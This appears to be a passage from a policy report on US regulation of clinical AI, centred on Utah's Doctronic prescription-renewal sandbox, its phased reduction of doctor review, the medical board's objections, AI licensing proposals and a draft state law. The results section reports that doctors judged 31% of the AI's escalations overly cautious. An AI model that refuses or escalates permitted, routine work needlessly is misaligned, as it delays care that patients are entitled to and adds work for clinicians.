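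The FDA loosened its interpretation in January 2026. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave a single specific recommendation rather than a list of options generally counted as a medical device. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The blood pressure program in the first section might not qualify, because several drugs would be reasonable for that patient. Where the change applies, it spares doctors from reading pointless alternatives, but it also leaves them with one suggestion and an approve button, which makes it easy to approve the suggestion without really reviewing it.

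The FDA's test would not have caught batch signing, because software that decides whether to pay a bill is not a medical device. Even if the test had applied, PxDx would have done well on it, because it relied on a short list that a doctor could have checked in a minute or two. The test covers only whether a professional can review a recommendation, and Cigna's doctors are accused of not reviewing them.

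### State laws on AI in health care

In 2025, American states introduced more than 250 bills on AI in health care, and 33 became law across 21 states, according to a tracker by the consultancy Manatt Health. Some of these laws require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, others regulate insurers, and a few reserve certain decisions for professionals.

Illinois has one of the strictest of these laws. Since August 2025, it has barred AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy and from conducting therapy with clients directly. A licensed therapist may use AI to draft a treatment plan only if she reviews and approves it. The law gives therapists firmer protection from replacement than anything in the nurses' contracts, but it also takes away an option from people who can't find or afford a therapist. It doesn't cover insurance claims, so it wouldn't have applied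 to PxDx. Even with the requirement to "review and approve" plans, therapists could end up reviewing them in name only.

Arizona's law addresses the practice in the Cigna case much more directly. Since mid-2026, it has required a medical director to individually review any denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. A doctor who signs denials in batches breaks the first requirement, whatever the software is called, and one who agrees with every result after a glance at the screen probably breaks the second. The law does not cover Zyter's Medicare reviews in Arizona, because Medicare is a federal programme.

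An insurer could still try to comply by having its doctors open each file for 20 seconds. Utah has drafted a definition of meaningful review, but regulators also need evidence that reviews meet it. They could require insurers to log which records the doctor opened and for how long, then have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of denials. With a sample of 400, a regulator would very probably notice if one denial in 50 was wrong, without waiting for the 5% of patients who appeal.

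## Utah's step-by-step removal of the doctor's review

Most of the laws described so far are meant to ensure that a person decides, but since January 2026 Utah has been testing an AI system that renews prescriptions with less and less checking by doctors. Doctronic, which owns the system, runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the state called the system autonomous and also promised to keep "clinicians at the center of care". A state senator added the slogan "doctor, not device". The promise fits the pilot's first stage, in which a doctor approves every renewal, much better than the last stage, in which doctors check the least.

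### What the state waived

State law lets only licensed professionals prescribe. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily suspend such rules for a single company while it tests a product, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, protects Doctronic from action by the state's licensing division for practising without a licence, as long as the company only renews prescriptions and follows the agreed procedure. The office can cancel the agreement at any time.

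The waiver also protects Doctronic's doctors from discipline by the division if they rely on the AI and take part only as the "named prescriber", without dealing with the patient, though an injured patient can still sue. Utah has therefore openly allowed doctors' names to appear on decisions they may not have examined, which is close to what critics accuse Cigna's medical directors of doing.

### How a renewal works

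The contract originally listed 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello. The list includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners, but excludes injectable drugs and controlled substances. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new treatment or change a dose.

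Amlodipine is on the list, so the man with high blood pressure from the first section could use the service. Suppose his doctor did prescribe it, and a year later he has run out of refills:

1. He creates an account, learns that he is dealing with an AI, and proves his identity.
2. He photographs the pill bottle, and the software reads his name, the drug and the dose.
3. The software checks a national prescription database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.
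4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether he has had side effects, new illnesses or allergies. It also asks which other medicines and supplements he takes and whether his blood tests are up to date.
5. It compares his answers with clinical guidelines. It then either approves the renewal or escalates the case to a Doctronic doctor licensed in Utah.

If he reports swollen ankles, a common side effect of amlodipine, the AI should escalate, since it isn't allowed to lower the dose itself. If he mentions the ibuprofen he takes for his knee, it has the same chance his doctor had to notice the problem. But it can't measure his blood pressure, and it depends on him to remember and answer accurately.

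The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can also refer it to a Doctronic doctor. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

### Three phases of review

The contract reduces the doctors' part in stages.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
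| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Phase one keeps a human in the loop. In phases two and three the AI acts first, which makes it autonomous clinical AI even though doctors later review some or all of its work. A doctor who spots a mistake in phase two can call the patient, who may already have taken the tablets.

Published accounts of the phases don't all match. Dinsmore gives the first threshold as 250 renewals for each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample. The contract is the more reliable source, and the state's description of phase two in a letter to the medical board matches it.

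Doctronic has moved more slowly than it hoped. In early July it expected to switch to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story. Fierce Healthcare found that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after launch, and according to reports from early November, a practitioner was still authorising every request. The original contract ran for 12 months from signing, so the pilot needed an extension to continue past late October. The contract allows one of up to a year.

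### The first results, for 1,000 requests

In May, the state published figures for the pilot's first five months. The table converts the percentages in Fierce Healthcare and in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* into counts per 1,000 requests.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal (72%)** | **720** |
| First doctor agreed (91% of the 720) | 655 |
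| First doctor wanted more information, but a second accepted the renewal | 43 |
| Neither doctor accepted the renewal | 22 |
| **AI escalated the case (28%)** | **280** |
| Doctor agreed with the escalation (69% of the 280) | 193 |
| Doctor thought it overly cautious (31% of the 280) | 87 |

At least one doctor accepted 698 of the 720 renewals, or 97%. The other 22 were not necessarily dangerous, because a doctor who withheld approval might only have wanted a recent blood test. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, but the office thought these weaknesses posed little danger to ordinary users.

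In phase one, a doctor sees all 22 disputed renewals before they reach the pharmacy. In phase three, a random 10% sample would include about two of them on average, and a 5% sample about one. The 10% sample would have roughly a one in ten chance of including none, and the 5% sample roughly a one in three chance. About 20 patients would receive a drug that two doctors would have questioned, and no doctor would ever look at their cases. A doctor would look at the other cases, but probably after the patients already had the drug.

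Sampling is much better at monitoring the system as a whole. If Doctronic renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year, a 10% sample would cover 10,000, and at the present rate doctors would dispute about 300 of those. If a software update doubled that rate, they would soon notice. Noticing the change would protect later patients, but not those whose cases revealed the problem.

### How far to trust the agreement rates

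Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, and their employer wants the pilot to reach the next phase. The state has started an independent evaluation.

The method of review also favours the AI. A second doctor checked only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The second doctor accepted about two-thirds of those renewals, which shows that the doctors differed in their judgments. Second doctors would probably have questioned some of the 655 renewals that the first approved if they had checked those as well.

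The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewing doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is encouraging, but the doctors judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. If the AI didn't find out that a patient was taking ibuprofen, the doctors wouldn't know either.

The figures are also less precise than they look. If they came from 250 requests, the AI recommended about 180 renewals, and about 5 of those stayed in dispute. The true rate of unresolved disputes could then plausibly be between 1% and 6%.

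There is even less evidence that patients benefit. The office has heard from people who like getting an answer at night or in their own language, but about three months in, it had no robust evidence of benefit. Doctronic bases its case on a real problem. Missed medication contributes to an estimated 125,000 American deaths a year, but no one knows how many of those deaths quicker refills would prevent.

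### What happens to the doctors' work

In phase one, Doctronic's doctors see all 1,000 requests. In phase three, they would see about a third as many, made up of the 280 escalated cases and between 36 and 72 of the renewals. The company's co-founder Adam Oskowitz, a physician, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to escalate fewer cases. But the state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

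The $4 price gives Doctronic a strong reason to want fewer reviews. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, $4 pays for about a minute and a half, so a review long enough to be meaningful could easily cost more than the patient pays.

Many doctors would gladly give up refill requests, which take time away from patients and add to burnout. But Oskowitz's plans go well beyond refills. He told the Associated Press that AI could eventually order tests and analyse results, so that each doctor could manage thousands more patients. That would help people who can't find a doctor, but it would also mean far fewer doctors were needed for the same number of patients.

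### The medical board asks the state to stop

Utah's Medical Licensing Board found out about the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, the board called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and new interactions, and decide whether the drug still works. They warned that without this review, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

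Speaking for himself, the board's chair, family doctor Alan Smith, told the Associated Press (AP) that officials had in effect said "you don't have a say in it". The AP reported that five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the pilot. Utah says that several medical professionals reviewed the pilot before its launch and that the state adopted many of their suggestions.

The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. This defends phase one well but doesn't answer the board's worry about software approving refills by itself. For that, the state relied on its power to hold the pilot in one phase until the results were good enough, and on later sampling. It also reminded the board that such letters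 should come out of public meetings.

Other organisations sided with the board. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, rejected the idea that renewals are a low-risk administrative task. Carney and Tipton, writing for the American College of Physicians, urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals unless independently validated evidence shows they are safe and effective.

However, the board's account of a refill partly describes an ideal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) points out in a 6 May memo that covering clinicians in ordinary practices often approve refills from a queue with little individual review. Utah's pharmacists can already give emergency refills without asking the prescriber. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and for some of them the alternative to Doctronic may be running out of tablets.

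If doctors usually just sign refills quickly, patients lose less than the board suggests when the signature is removed. But the memo also says that records matter most for the long-term conditions Doctronic handles, because the right dose can change with a patient's kidney function, blood pressure or mood.

Zach Boyd, who directs the office, told Fierce Healthcare that it has since set up a joint working group with the board. The State of Utah's *AI in Clinical Medicine* lists the group's tasks, which include reviewing what each AI may do, examining the evidence that it is competent, and making recommendations to the board. The office has also asked the board to help assess about 40 proposals for new pilots. The board is now consulted earlier, but its role is still advisory and, like the Kaiser unions, it can be overruled.

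### What the criticism changed

In response to criticism of the drug list from doctors and pharmacists, the May memo proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. It also proposed that, before renewing a blood thinner such as apixaban, the AI ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, new painkillers and planned operations. Any "yes" would send the case to a doctor, and the patient would see one after about 90 days regardless of the answers.

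The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause removed and the cap lifted for renewals in the pilot, because the AI was exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes a doctor to a lawsuit. The pilot improvements listed in the office's later slides include changes to the terms and the removal of one drug.

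The office was more lenient about medical records. It considered requiring Doctronic either to obtain the patient's full record or to arrange a free video visit. Instead, it recommended that the company encourage patients to accept one of these and record the reason if they refused. A requirement would have shut out some people without a regular doctor, who stand to gain most.

The memo's other, weaker reason is that full records would add little safety because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin and levothyroxine, and the memo mentions kidney tests for people on metformin and thyroid tests among the useful information in a record. It also calls for a blood test before continued use of chlorthalidone, another drug on the list.

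The critics could not veto the pilot, but they probably made it safer for patients who take blood thinners. The American Medical Association wants doctors to have this influence over design. Utah would have got the advice sooner if it had asked the board before the launch.

### Do doctors review each acne prescription?

In October 2026 Utah approved more pilots that could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). The same month the state allowed Nolla Health's AI to write initial prescriptions for topical acne treatments. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla 12 months from the day it launches the service.

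News reports seem to disagree about the doctor's role. The headline *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) suggests that no doctor is involved. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* says only that patients don't need an in-person visit, so a doctor could still check the case remotely. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes physician oversight with three stages of review.

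These reports are consistent if Nolla's pilot follows Doctronic's pattern, in which doctors check every prescription at first and fewer later. This is the most likely reading. "Without a doctor" would then describe how the pilot could eventually run, and a doctor would still review the cases of patients who sign up in the first months.

Nolla's AI has a harder task than Doctronic's in one respect, because no doctor has already diagnosed the patient. Rosacea, for example, can look like acne but needs different treatment. However, a poorly chosen skin cream usually does less harm than a poorly chosen heart drug. The American College of Physicians would accept autonomous AI for simple, low-risk decisions, and treating acne might qualify. Nolla's prices start at $4.99 a month, which again leaves little to pay for a doctor's time.

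### Should an AI hold a licence?

Sandbox contracts expire, so states that want to keep such services need a permanent rule. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told the Associated Press that "we have crossed a threshold" and compared Utah's waiver to a medical licence for something that isn't human. He wants AI prescribing to meet standards as demanding as those for doctors, though he doesn't oppose it. Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, who disagree about whether AI does better with a doctor's help, have proposed a licensing scheme with a colleague, Bergman.

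Utah's office is considering a model based on how doctors qualify. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then supervise it as it supervises doctors. The office is also studying alternatives, such as requiring the AI to work under a collaborating physician or to perform well in clinical trials.

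The comparison with newly qualified doctors has limits because a company can replace the model behind its service in an afternoon, while a doctor doesn't change that fast. According to TechTarget, Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. A licence for AI would therefore have to apply to a particular version and task, with new tests after a major change.

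It is also unclear who should license software that prescribes. States license people and the FDA regulates devices, and this software resembles both. Doctronic considers its AI part of medical practice, which the states regulate. Its executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission, and the FDA had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the news agency's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The FDA joined the licensing debate in August 2026 with a non-binding discussion paper.

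The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written the most permissive proposal. Its model bill for state legislatures would license companies to deliver care through AI, including AI that diagnoses and prescribes without supervision of each case. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), from Azra Bihorac's publication on AI in medicine, describes the September version:

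- A company first receives a provisional licence for two years. It gets a full one if its AI performs at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider".
- If the state doesn't decide on an application within 90 days, the provisional licence issues automatically on the company's sworn statement.
- Two-thirds of an advisory board, which the governor appoints, must approve any rule that materially restricts what the AI may do. No other licensing board may restrict reliance on the service.
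- The doctor whom a company names as its medical director is not automatically liable for what the AI does.

The August version of the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) defends the two-thirds rule as a way to base decisions on safety data rather than "professional turf wars". The concern is fair, since doctors on a licensing board have an interest in limiting a competitor. But if officials were slow, the bill would let a company start treating patients on its own word, which does not seem to rely on safety data. The institute also promises certainty to investors, who have money at stake just as doctors do.

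Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026. A version titled the *Clinical AI Services Act* also went to ALEC, an organisation that circulates model bills among state legislators.

The American Medical Association (AMA) objects to giving AI a licence to practise medicine, but it doesn't reject autonomous AI altogether. In a framework published on 13 October, it wrote that clinical authority should be "earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The AMA uses the word "licensure" but defines it in a footnote as permission for a system to work in a defined clinical role. Under that approach, a state might authorise one version of Doctronic's AI to renew amlodipine, whereas the Cicero bill would license the company as a provider of care.

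The AMA's version is easier to test, because regulators can measure how well a system renews amlodipine prescriptions but not how well it "practises medicine". It also reserves the title of physician for people, which protects doctors' standing but not their work or income from tasks AI is allowed to do.

Utah's slides summarise the Federation of State Medical Boards' work on AI as covering governance, accountability, physician oversight and guidance for boards. Doctronic's proposal to Utah cited the federation's call for collaboration between doctors, regulators and innovators. Utah's medical board heard about the pilot after it had begun.

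### The draft law of 24 November

Utah's office has since drafted permanent rules with Dave Shallenberger, a state representative, for the legislature's 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) sets out the text. The draft has no bill number yet, and the office is asking for comments. The draft sorts clinical AI into three classes, which closely match the blood pressure examples in the first section.

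| Class | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drafts or suggests, and takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision" | Proposes amlodipine for the doctor to approve |
| Directive | Acts before a provider reviews the case, under an approved written protocol | Tells the patient to double his dose |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes "without meaningful review" | Diagnoses hypertension and issues the prescription |

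Only assistive systems could operate freely. The other two classes would need a sandbox agreement like Doctronic's, with regular audits.

For a review to be meaningful, a licensed provider would have to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, and have the authority to change or reject it. Five practices would not count:

- looking at only some of the outputs
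- looking at an output once the patient already has it
- making sure that the software worked or the paperwork was filled in, and nothing more
- treating an output as approved unless the clinician objects
- review by a clinician who is too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge the case

By this definition, only phase one of Doctronic's pilot can include meaningful review. Phase two fails because the doctor looks at cases afterwards, and phase three fails because she looks at only a sample. In April the state had defended phase three to the medical board as "continued clinical oversight". The draft would still allow phase three within the sandbox, but nobody could call it a doctor's review of the patient's case, which is more honest than a rule that treats a signature as a decision.

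The last item on the list goes further than most laws because it makes the clinician's workload part of the test. Even phase one could fail if Doctronic gave its doctors too many renewals an hour. But the draft, as Nonalgorithmic describes it, sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload, so an inspector would have to decide how many cases are too many and would need records of how long each review took.

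Hospitals would have to answer six questions in writing about every AI tool, including which version is running, who may act on its output and who is told when it fails. They also couldn't require anyone to use a tool as a condition of employment. This would give a nurse in Utah wider protection than the Montefiore contract does but, like the contract, it wouldn't stop a hospital from eliminating her job.

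### Who would pay for a mistake in Utah

In *Policy Work*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy calls for a rule that "puts responsibility where the real decision was made", and the draft's liability rules follow that principle. Courts would presume that a clinician who acts on a wrong AI output met the standard of care if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. A patient's lawyer could rebut the presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption wouldn't protect the hospital or the developer.

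Suppose the blood pressure software misreads the man's dose as 5 mg when he takes 10 mg, and his doctor approves the renewal. If the screen showed only the wrong dose, she would be presumed to have acted properly. If the correct dose also appeared two lines below, his lawyer would have a good argument that she should have noticed.

This would make the doctor less of a liability sink, since she would no longer answer for errors she could not have seen. But the presumption covers a clinician who acts on the AI's output, and Nonalgorithmic mentions no equivalent for one who overrides it. The draft states that declining to use AI is not in itself a breach of the standard of care, but that protects an overriding doctor only a little, so a cautious one would still have a legal reason to agree with the software.

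How a doctor reviews a case could also matter in court. Nonalgorithmic cites an experiment in which about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read a scan once, after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% for one who had also read it beforehand. A doctor may be legally safer if she records her own view first, although doing so seemed to make some decisions worse in the diagnostic trials.

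For directive and autonomous systems, the draft treats whoever controls the software as a health care provider, so patients could sue them for malpractice. This covers the developer and anyone who can in practice configure or disable the system, which might include a hospital. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them without proving how much each was to blame. No sandbox agreement could waive this liability.

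A company would therefore be responsible for its AI's mistakes even if no doctor saw the case, which answers part of Parsons and Rodman's argument about accountability.

Federal policy may move in the opposite direction. From 28 December 2026, certified health record systems will no longer have to disclose how their predictive tools were built or how well they perform. Utah's draft would require hospitals to obtain that information before using a tool. Senator Bill Cassidy has also circulated a draft bill under which Medicare would test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own. That would depart from Medicare's payment rule for scans, which requires a physician's final read.
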